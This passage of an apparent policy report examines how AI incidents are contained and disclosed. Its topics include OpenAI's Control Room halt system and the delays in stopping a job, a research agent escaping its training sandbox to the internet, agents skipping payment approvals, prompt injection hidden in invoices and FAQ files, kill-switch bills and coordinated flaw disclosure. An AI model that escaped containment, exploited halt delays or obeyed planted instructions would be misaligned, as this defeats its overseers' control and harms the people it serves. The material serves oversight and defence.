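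### OpenAI's halt system and its pauses

The 35-second figure in the table comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which its research models run and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. A monitor or a member of staff marks the job for stopping. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request. The delay occurs because that software stores permissions for a short time, so a job marked for stopping can keep using an old one. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

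If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the models it covers stop producing output. That is a sensible choice for research, where an outage wastes time and money, but it would be less suitable for a hospital.

The 35 seconds begins only when a person or monitor triggers an intervention. Under rules it published in August 2026, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. In those two half hours and the final 35 seconds, the invented company's 200 agents could take 36,350 actions. An instantaneous halt would prevent 350 of them, while deciding to intervene one minute sooner would prevent 600.

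On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent reached the internet from a closed training environment. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a member of staff acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was of the highest priority, they exceeded the company's month-old limit by about two hours. Detection was reasonably quick, so the weak point was the response between the acknowledgement and the stop.

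OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company would resume only after validating its fixes and doing further adversarial testing. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with improvements to the model's alignment. Retraining in this way is about as close as a developer can come to wiping an infected computer, though it is far more expensive.

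OpenAI had paused work before. After the incident at Hugging Face in July, it immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it checked each job before letting it resume. It later halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI wrote that the work had involved great cost and delay.

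The September pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes training without live internet access and an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The automatic stop replaces a slow human decision for that kind of event. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

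These are substantial measures, and the pauses are some of the best evidence that a leading developer will give up time for safety. But OpenAI chose when to pause, set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. Control Room also covers only research, while the company's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model down. Control Room stops a model from producing more output but does not undo what the model has done, and a program that an agent has already started on another computer might keep running.

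### The espionage campaign of 2025

Stopping misuse of a model at once may not be the best choice. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows the difficulty. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. Meanwhile, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The attackers had aimed at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a small number of them.

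Attackers can do a lot in ten days with a model that can send several requests a second. But if Anthropic had banned the first account within the hour and stopped there, the attackers would have known they were being watched. They could have moved to other accounts or another company's model, and Anthropic might never have learned the names of the other targets. Banning accounts one by one while the inquiry continued was a compromise between protecting the current victims and finding the rest. Without a timeline for each victim, outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier ban or warning would have saved any victim's data.

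A ban only stops the attackers from using that model. If they have already stolen passwords from a chemical company, those passwords still work. The company has to find the intruders in its network, change the passwords and check what the intruders took. It can't start until it knows about the breach, so notifying the company may help it more than the ban does.

### What victims get

Victims have a similar problem when no criminal is involved. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the October guidance leaves them "dangerously exposed". The agencies do recommend that developers set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents, and the eighth practice covers coordinating with those outsiders. But they wrote the ten practices primarily for the organisations that train and evaluate agents, and provided no separate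 list for a company that finds somebody else's agent in its systems.

The victim's checklist can be short. The victim should save its logs, revoke any login the agent used, and ask the developer for the times of the agent's actions, the accounts and network addresses it used, and a contact who can answer at night. It should also ask whether all of the agent's runs have stopped, because the developer may have ended only one. The developer has most of these facts, but the victim may not know which developer to call.

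CISA has since issued guidance for defending against agentic AI intrusions, as government bodies and critical infrastructure face more attacks that use AI, Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. The guidance should help organisations that have a security team. The furniture importer doesn't have one, and would probably benefit more from a phone number it could call.

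### National emergencies

Proposals for AI emergencies deal with incidents that the developer and the victims cannot contain themselves, and the first task is to decide when an incident has reached that point. *All Governances Papers*, from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls short of the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is the most serious. These thresholds would help a government to plan, but an official in the first hour of an incident will not know how much damage it will eventually do, so a plan that waits for the damage to reach the national threshold will start late.

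Governments could look for warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which decide in advance which developments would signal a coming threat and then watch for them. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that could in theory signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. On this view, each control incident that a developer reports could be an indication of something larger. The method depends on those reports, and US developers can still keep many of them private.

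Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government could prepare for sudden national security threats from AI, drawing on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do after it happens. He divides this work into response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (having infrastructure and institutions that can survive if containment fails). Resilience may be more useful for now, because hospitals and power companies that can work without their AI systems can also better withstand an ordinary cyberattack.

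In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the US research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend, among other things, that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. Early design matters during an incident because emergency officials can only use the controls that engineers have already built. For another RAND report, *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) had participants play the president's senior security advisers in an AI crisis.

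The most contentious proposals concern the power to order a shutdown. Stan describes two bills in the US Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced after the Hugging Face incident, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave the decision with companies. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models, with regular checks that it works.

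Experts cited by Stan doubt that a switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world, which engineers design to keep running when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. Control Room suggests that a central stop is feasible for one company's research, but a public model running on several companies' computers is a harder case, and no such system could stop people from running copies of published weights.

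There is still a good argument for giving a public official the power to order a shutdown. A company might hesitate to shut down its main source of income, and the harm may fall on people who are not its customers. The official would need a high threshold for using the power and a quick way to reverse a mistake, since a shutdown could itself disrupt hospitals or banks. In most cases the official would also depend on the company to identify the right systems and confirm that they had stopped.

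## Coordinating the repair of shared flaws

Revoking an agent's logins protects one company. If the agent misbehaved because of a flaw in its design, the vendor's other customers are exposed to the same flaw, and so may be the customers of rival vendors who built on the same model. Someone has to identify these vendors and get them to repair their products, preferably before criminals learn of the flaw. Security specialists do this through coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it after giving them time to do so.

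### From a private report to a public notice

Suppose a researcher discovers that an invoice agent sometimes skips the step at which a person approves a payment. The researcher suspects that other vendors' agents do the same, and asks the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) for help. The case would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher sends a report with enough detail for someone else to see the flaw.
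2. CERT/CC tries to reproduce the flaw and decides whether to take the case.
3. CERT/CC works out which other products have the flaw and contacts their vendors in confidence.
4. The vendors, the researcher and CERT/CC agree on a publication date. The period of secrecy before it is called an embargo.
5. The vendors write and test their repairs while CERT/CC follows their progress.
6. CERT/CC publishes a description of the flaw and advice for customers.

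CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists common problems with coordinated disclosure, such as a flaw becoming public before the vendor has heard of it, a second person reporting a flaw that is already under embargo, and vendors whose disclosure policies conflict. When a vendor never replies, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre tries to alert those downstream, such as companies that build on the vendor's product.

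CERT/CC cannot order anyone to repair a flaw, so it relies on a deadline. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it discloses a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a repair exists. The *Overview* counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, which could be slightly later. CERT/CC may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the repair requires changing an established standard. Vendors can also negotiate a different date. CERT/CC has the final say over what it publishes, but the person who found the flaw is not bound by its policy and can end an embargo at any time by disclosing the flaw.

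CERT/CC manages its cases on VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a web platform where the researcher and the vendors can discuss a case together. If Birch, one of the vendors, asks how often the agent skips the approval step, the others can read the answer too. CERT/CC promises to respond to users within three days. A vendor needs an account to see a report or join the discussion. This is no trouble for a large software company but may slow down a start-up that has never heard of CERT/CC.

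When the embargo ends, CERT/CC publishes a Vulnerability Note. Vendors can add a statement, even after publication, and CERT/CC includes it unedited.

### Choosing the publication date

Suppose five vendors' agents share the approval flaw, and all five vendors hear about it on day 0. Alder has a repair ready on day 5, Birch on day 12, Cedar on day 20 and Dogwood on day 45. Elm never produces one. For simplicity, each repair reaches all of the vendor's customers on the day it is ready.

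The table counts exposure in vendor-days, where one vendor-day is a day on which one vendor's customers have no repair.

| Publication | Customers still exposed on that day | Vendor-days before publication | Vendor-days after publication, up to day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Dogwood's and Elm's | 77 | 95 |
| Day 45 | Elm's | 127 | 45 |
| Day 90 | Elm's | 172 | 0 |

With publication on day 20, for example, the vendor-days before publication total 5 + 12 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 77. After publication, Dogwood's customers wait another 25 days and Elm's are still waiting 70 days later, which adds 25 + 70 = 95 vendor-days.

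Every row adds up to 172, because publishing a flaw does not repair it. Publication changes the kind of exposure. Before it, customers are at risk only from people who have found the flaw themselves. Afterwards anyone can read about it, including the customers, who can protect themselves by switching off automatic payments.

Let *m* be how many times more likely an attack on an unprotected customer becomes after publication, and let *f* be the share of customers who ignore the warning. A vendor-day after publication then carries *m* × *f* times the risk of one before it. If publication makes attacks 10 times more likely and half the customers ignore the warning, *m* × *f* is 5. The total risk is then 77 + (5 × 95) = 552 for publication on day 20, 352 for day 45 and 172 for day 90, so waiting looks best. If only 5% ignore the warning, *m* × *f* is 0.5 and the totals are about 125, 150 and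 172, so publishing early is better. Publishing early is also better if criminals already know about the flaw, because they then learn little from publication. This is a good reason for CERT/CC's exception for flaws that attackers are already using.

The calculation treats the repair dates as fixed, which makes the long embargo look better than it is. Dogwood may have finished on day 45 because that was the deadline, and might have taken until day 90 if the deadline had been later. Elm's customers gain little from the longer wait, since no repair is coming and nobody has told them to look for another product. Unless attacks have already begun, day 45 seems the best of the three dates.

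An attacker may also work out what Alder changed in its early repair and try the same flaw on Alder's rivals. CERT/CC could ask everyone to hold their repairs until day 45, but that would leave the customers of Alder, Birch and Cedar exposed for another 98 vendor-days. Releasing Alder's repair at once, without explaining its purpose, would usually be better.

### Where AI differs from ordinary software

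The five vendors sell similar products, but some flaws affect a much wider range of AI systems. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe universal flaws, which can appear in many general-purpose AI systems at once. They surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same weakness.

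Telling more vendors about a flaw makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five vendors and nearly 40% with fifty. A coordinator might therefore tell the model developers first, and the companies that build on their models only when a repair is nearly ready. Publishing is the only way to reach most people who run copies of an open-weight model.

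Vendors may also deny that there is anything to repair. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts this definition for machine learning, but warns that some of the resulting questions are difficult and may require a new approach. The definition works well when everyone agrees on the policy, for example that strangers should not be able to read a bank's customer files. It is harder to say which security policy a chatbot violates when it encourages a user's delusions, and the vendor may reply that the model is working as designed. Vendors also decide which kinds of attack they will accept reports about. Google sorts attacks through prompts into four categories, and its vulnerability programme accepts reports about three of them.

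*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposes a specialised process for reporting AI flaws, because people now report harms from AI largely ad hoc. This would help with problems such as flattery and delusions, but reporters would also have to work out whether a flaw belongs in the AI process or the existing one. Publishing vendor statements, as CERT/CC does, is a modest way to get around some disputes. A vendor that rejects a report can explain why in the published note, and customers can decide whom to believe.

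CVE identifiers fit many AI flaws poorly. They are most useful when customers can use them to identify which version of a product to replace, but a developer can change a hosted model without its customers noticing. The same model may also behave differently on the developer's website and inside another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, since local laws differ. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Someone must also decide whether five similar behaviours in five models are one flaw or five, and may have to guess.

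It is also harder to say when an AI flaw is repaired. Alder can close the flaw completely by adding ordinary software that blocks every payment without an approval, but retraining the model to ask for approval more reliably may only make the failure rarer. If retraining cuts an attacker's success rate from 40% of attempts to 2%, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Calling such a flaw "patched" in a public notice could badly mislead customers. Coordinators should therefore ask vendors for the failure rate before and after the repair and the number of trials behind each figure.

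Failures that happen only occasionally are also harder to confirm. If an agent skips the approval step once in 20 runs, a coordinator who tests it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the failure, and may reject an accurate report as mistaken.

The Software Engineering Institute still thinks the old process is worth keeping. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, believes that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported because there was no formal route, and that reports often go to a single vendor. McIlvenny wants AI researchers to learn the security field's methods and adapt them where necessary. AI systems are also easier to access than some older technologies. CERT/CC notes that outsiders can often reach them through a fairly standard interface, whereas internet-connected devices tend to use poorly documented protocols.

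### Protection for people who report flaws

Coordinated disclosure depends on people being willing to report what they find. A researcher who probes a model may break the vendor's terms of use, and the vendor could close the researcher's account or sue. In the United States, copyright law also restricts bypassing technical locks on software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions, and *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, listed 24 August as the deadline for asking it to renew or extend them.

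Members of the group behind FLARE-AI first argued that good-faith security research on AI deserved legal protection, and that disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security flaws. According to MIT, they then tried out their ideas with hundreds of volunteers who probed AI models at DEF CON, a hacker convention. At a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI, participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing findings. McIlvenny spoke there and co-wrote the resulting paper.

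The usual protection is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. The rules might require researchers to test only their own accounts, stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, take no more data than they need and report promptly. These conditions address most of the worry that criminals will pose as researchers, since few criminals report what they find. But a vendor can only make promises for itself, so the researcher testing invoice agents would need a promise from all five vendors, including Elm, which doesn't answer its mail. A law could protect the research whichever vendor is involved. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbours essential, and accept that better reporting forms do not settle whether a researcher is liable.

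Anonymity is an easier way to protect reporters, but only 3 of the 12 channels surveyed allow it. Anonymity also makes coordination harder. On VINCE, a reporter without an account cannot talk to the vendors or follow the case.

Evidence of a flaw is sometimes illegal to possess. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, for example, a researcher may commit a crime by keeping one, even if only to show the developer. Few of the 12 channels have instructions for this case.

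### FLARE-AI

The researchers released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. It sends one report to several recipients, so the person who found the flaw doesn't have to fill in a form for each. Reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, according to MIT.

To design the FLARE-AI reporting form, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CISA. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive the reports wanted detail. Existing forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. FLARE-AI requires six answers and has up to 30 fields for people who want to add detail. Users are asked at the start whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and then see only the questions that apply. Another early question is whether the report involves sexual images of children.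 Anyone who answers yes gets directions to the proper authorities instead of an upload button.

The form accepts reports of malfunctions as well as attacks, so the furniture importer could use it for the 31 payments. It then suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, CERT/CC and an incident database. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report, which is sensible because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

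When FLARE-AI was released, it was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Even a finished version would struggle to reach vendors that have no channel for reports, which made up more than a third of those Piao and colleagues examined. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. This helped improve the form but could not show what recipients would do with real reports. Longpre and colleagues leave the question of whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or makes coordination more effective to later research.

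A report can also go to ten organisations without anyone coordinating them. Each may assume that another is following up on the repairs, and a public database might publish the flaw before the developer has read the report. It would help if every report that involves several vendors named one recipient, such as CERT/CC, as the coordinator.

### When AI finds flaws in bulk

AI models can now find flaws in ordinary software much faster than people can deal with them. *Policy Pulse* described a team that produced more than 100 critical findings in 48 hours, and people still checked the results before they went out.

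If a coordination centre that can handle 10 reports a day begins to receive 50, its backlog will grow by 40 a day. By the twelfth day the backlog will have passed 450, and a new report will wait more than 45 days for review, longer than CERT/CC's whole embargo. Hiring a few more analysts would only delay this. But if four in five of the reports are duplicates, because several teams have pointed similar models at the same software, a program that merged them would bring the flow back to 10 a day. *Policy Pulse* recommends grouping duplicates aggressively and requiring machine-readable evidence. However, two reports that look alike may describe different flaws, and the centre could close one of them by mistake.

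Vendors face the same surge in reported flaws, and some popular software depends on a few volunteers, so they would like longer embargoes before flaws are published. But if one team can find a flaw with an AI model, a criminal may find it the same way, which makes long embargoes increasingly dangerous. The only obvious way to satisfy both concerns is to write, test and install repairs faster, and AI may help with that too.

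The CVE programme, which MITRE runs and CISA alone funds, is growing rapidly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability coordination branch, said in April 2026 that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme. That seems reasonable, since these companies' models will produce many of the new vulnerability reports.

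Gold Eagle, the US coordination group announced in July 2026, is meant to deal with part of this problem. An executive order in June told the Treasury, the Defense Department, the NSA and the national cyber director's office to set it up. Its members are supposed to share information about flaws, coordinate their responses and avoid duplicating work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). For example, if a bank and a hospital network run the same program, they should not each have to discover a new flaw in it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said developers of open-source AI models would take part, but did not name them.

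Less duplication would help everyone in the queue. The group could also help decide which flaws need attention first, because hospitals and power companies know which programs they cannot operate without. But a flaw in how an AI model behaves, such as a tendency to skip approvals, seems to fall outside the group's announced purpose and may still have to go through CERT/CC or the developers.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

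On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). No vendor could patch these weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

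The US government heard before the public did. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and NIST's AI centre about unexpectedly fast progress, in private talks that began in the summer. The public heard on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon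 and Microsoft, backed a faster move the same day. On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to start with their critical and high-risk systems.

None of these statements named the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They say they told the government promptly, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates.

In July, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks in some detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in production, so withholding the details would not have protected any customers.

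In December there was a strong case for keeping the methods secret. NIST's post-quantum standards already provided the repair, but installing it takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years for their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Nearly all users would still be exposed in the weeks after publication, so publishing the methods would mostly help attackers. CERT/CC's policy also makes an exception to its 45-day disclosure deadline for flaws that require a change to an established standard.

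It is less clear that the names of the algorithms should stay secret. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that people panic without solid information, and that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can knock out important systems. Outsiders have already looked for clues to the affected algorithms in NSA guidance that lists encryption methods to remove, but their guesses remain unconfirmed. Determined attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, can study the same list, so the secrecy may confuse defenders, such as hospital IT departments, more than it confuses attackers.

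The decision to tell the NSA first is also open to criticism. The agency protects American networks but also breaks other countries' codes, so it could have had a reason to keep the weaknesses quiet. Soghoian points out that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. There is no public evidence that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. According to VandeHei, it warned people within months, sooner than even the companies expected. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputes that it is slowing AI down.

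An ordinary embargo has an end date, but the companies have not announced one here. NIST plans to publish a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. The companies could promise to publish their methods once those algorithms are out of use. Until then, they could let a few independent cryptographers check the findings.

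## Advice, guidance and exercises

Most organisations have no cryptographers or AI specialists to consult. The furniture importer employs nobody who could explain why its agent made 31 payments, or who would know what to ask the vendor. Response bodies fill some of this gap. They help diagnose the problem during an emergency, and at other times they can review an organisation's logs and contracts, write guides and run exercises.

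### Help with a diagnosis

In *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team*, McIlvenny presented AISIRT as a team to call when an AI system is "acting funky". The cause may be a design defect, poisoned data (deliberately corrupted training data) or an attack on the running system, and these can all look the same from outside.

A consultant could test the importer's agent on a copy of the accounts with no bank attached. If the agent tries to pay ordinary invoices that the consultant has already checked for hidden text, a design defect is the most likely explanation. If it does so only after reading one supplier's invoice, that invoice may contain a planted instruction. Poisoned data is harder to spot. If a fault appeared when the vendor retrained the model and affects only certain kinds of invoice, the consultant has reason to ask where the new training data came from, though a clerk's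 labelling mistake can have the same effect as sabotage. The consultant should not clear the agent after only 20 clean runs, since that result is compatible with a fault that occurs about one time in seven.

An outsider can also check parts of a system that its suppliers don't. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a call centre's AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. The model's developer finds nothing wrong with the model, and the company that adapted it finds nothing wrong in its own logs, because the cause is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the call centre's FAQ file.

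*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation of In-Q-Tel's 2024 guide, warned that finding the cause of a real incident can take weeks. In-Q-Tel wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it, setting out what to do with the system during those weeks. The importer's plan could fit on one page, with instructions to cut the agent off from the bank, keep the logs, match invoices by hand and call two listed phone numbers. An organisation without AI experts probably gains more from a plan like this than from an excellent diagnosis, because it can stay open while somebody else works on the cause.

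Response teams can also borrow specialists, as AISIRT does from Carnegie Mellon and its partners. But Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services points out, in an abstract collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, that the engineers and data scientists who know a model's history may never have taken part in an incident response. A borrowed specialist could destroy evidence by retraining the model too soon, so it would be wise to pair each one with an experienced responder.

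### Logs and contracts

Advice before an incident is often more useful than advice during one, because responders cannot go back and record what an agent read. In the same collection, James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists what to record, including the time, the user or program that acted, the full request and reply, the documents the system retrieved, and an identifier that links events across several services. An adviser can check the importer's logs by picking a payment from last month and asking the staff to reconstruct it. If they can't tell which invoice the agent had read, the logs need improving. Fuller logs also create a privacy risk, since they contain customers' names and bank details. The coalition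 recommends adding privacy controls and deciding how long to keep the data when designing the system.

Investigating an incident can also require the supplier's records. In another of the Japanese institute's invented cases, a company's AI gives bad instructions because a supplier trained it on mislabelled data. Nobody can confirm the cause because the supplier did not keep the necessary training logs. A customer could avoid this problem by requiring the logs in the contract, which could also require notice of model changes and a contact who answers at weekends.

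Contracts can also settle who bears the cost of an agent's mistakes. The institute discusses a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, which countries can adopt. Suppose the importer's agent orders 4,000 chairs instead of 40. Under Article 7, the order is attributed to whoever the parties agreed on or, if they agreed nothing, to the importer as the user of the system. Under Article 8, however, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the importer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew that or should have known.

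The institute warns that, because AI is widely known to behave unpredictably, a court might decide that a user such as the importer should have expected surprises. It would be safer for the importer and its suppliers to agree in advance that any order above a certain value takes effect only after a person confirms it.

### Three guides compared

The ten key practices that US agencies published in October 2026 are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The Japanese institute, the Coalition for Secure AI and In-Q-Tel wrote for a wider group that includes organisations that only use AI. All three build on ordinary incident response.

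| Guide | Intended readers | Incidents covered | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Executives, response teams and policymakers, with some thought for small firms | Unexpected AI behaviour that breaks ethical or safety norms and exceeds what an organisation or society will tolerate | The chief AI officer and chief information security officer take the lead |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security chiefs, engineers, responders, compliance staff and project managers | A long list of attacks, misuse and malfunctions; the sample playbooks cover only attacks | An incident commander, AI engineers, lawyers and communications staff, with duties for each task |
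| Brennen, for In-Q-Tel | Practitioners | Undesirable or unexpected AI behaviour that harms people or property, or could do so | Each organisation names who takes part, who decides and who is accountable |

The coalition gives the most detailed instructions. When a model is taken offline, for example, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, an engineer does the work, the lawyers advise and the communications staff are told. Assigning these roles beforehand could save a large company an hour of argument, but at the importer one person might hold all four.

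The coalition's sample playbooks cover fewer kinds of incident than its list does. The list includes agents that take unexpected actions, and gives the example of an AI system that closes a curtain when somebody says "thanks". But all six playbooks deal with attacks, so the importer would find its problem on the list but no procedure for handling it.

This could be a serious gap, because according to Brennen, 95% of the 169 incidents that In-Q-Tel analysed in 2021 involved no attacker. Today's share may be quite different, since those incidents took place between 1988 and 2021, before most companies had heard of AI agents. They also came from public media, and victims of attacks often keep quiet. Still, the figure would have to be far too high for malfunctions to be a minor concern.

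Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) is more useful for getting managers' attention than for telling engineers what to do, and it states that it is not a list of best practices. But its two measures, observability and controllability, can serve as a quick self-assessment. The importer can cut the agent off but cannot follow its decisions, so it falls in the group the institute calls "limited observation".

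The institute's long-term proposal is more doubtful. An AI "incident judge" would infer the cause of an incident, choose the smallest necessary shutdown and improve with experience. This could save time when agents act faster than people can follow, but it would also add another AI system that could fail. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in investigations.

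In-Q-Tel's guide looks like the best starting point for a small organisation because much of it consists of questions. Its nine topics for an incident policy include how to reproduce and verify an incident, how to keep track of who has handled the evidence, and when to watch a suspicious system instead of stopping it. Anthropic faced this last question during the espionage campaign of 2025. A public body that wants something closer to a finished plan can adapt the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, which leaves a blank for the agency's name. The risk with any template is that an organisation fills in its name but never uses the plan.

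### NIST's plans and the fly-away kits

At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two initial lines of work. The first would update existing cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI. The second would produce recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunctions, particularly those that threaten national security or public safety. The second is more important because there is less to build on. Smaller incidents, such as 31 mistaken payments for furniture, would fall well outside its priorities.

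People at the workshop disagreed about how much needs to change. Nelson, who co-wrote NIST's current guide, asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance. That is a sensible test because the guide is meant for response teams in all organisations, including those that use no AI. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity criticised both those who think existing plans cover AI and those who want to start again. He argued that the usual stages still apply but each has a weak point. Containment, for instance, has to limit what an agent is authorised to do, whereas older plans isolate part of a network. The importer's case supports his argument, because isolating the bookkeeper's computer would not have stopped an agent that ran on the vendor's servers and had its own login to the bank.

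The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also asked NIST to include AI in the "technical capabilities (e.g., fly-away kits)" of response teams. The plan doesn't define a fly-away kit, but responders generally use the term for equipment that they keep packed and can take to a victim at short notice. An AI version might include storage for logs, software for reading an agent's records, and a computer powerful enough to run a copy of the affected model away from any network. It would suit a power station or a military base that runs a model on its own machines. It would be less useful at the importer's office, because most of the evidence would be on the vendor's servers rather than the bookkeeper's laptop.

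It is unclear whether any team has such a kit. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by 27 August the government had completed a public output for 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54, and that another 33 were impossible to verify from public information. The review discusses model testing at some length but does not mention the kits.

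### The tabletop exercise of June 2024

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through a hypothetical one. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI specialists. According to CISA, the companies included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and the agencies included the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* adds that British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies observed.

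The three-part scenario was a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA kept the details private at the time but has since posted the scenario online. Participants had to work out what makes an incident an AI incident, what information they would need from one another, and how companies and the government should work together. One aim was to agree on vocabulary, because some of the AI companies were new to this kind of work and others had been doing it with CISA for years.

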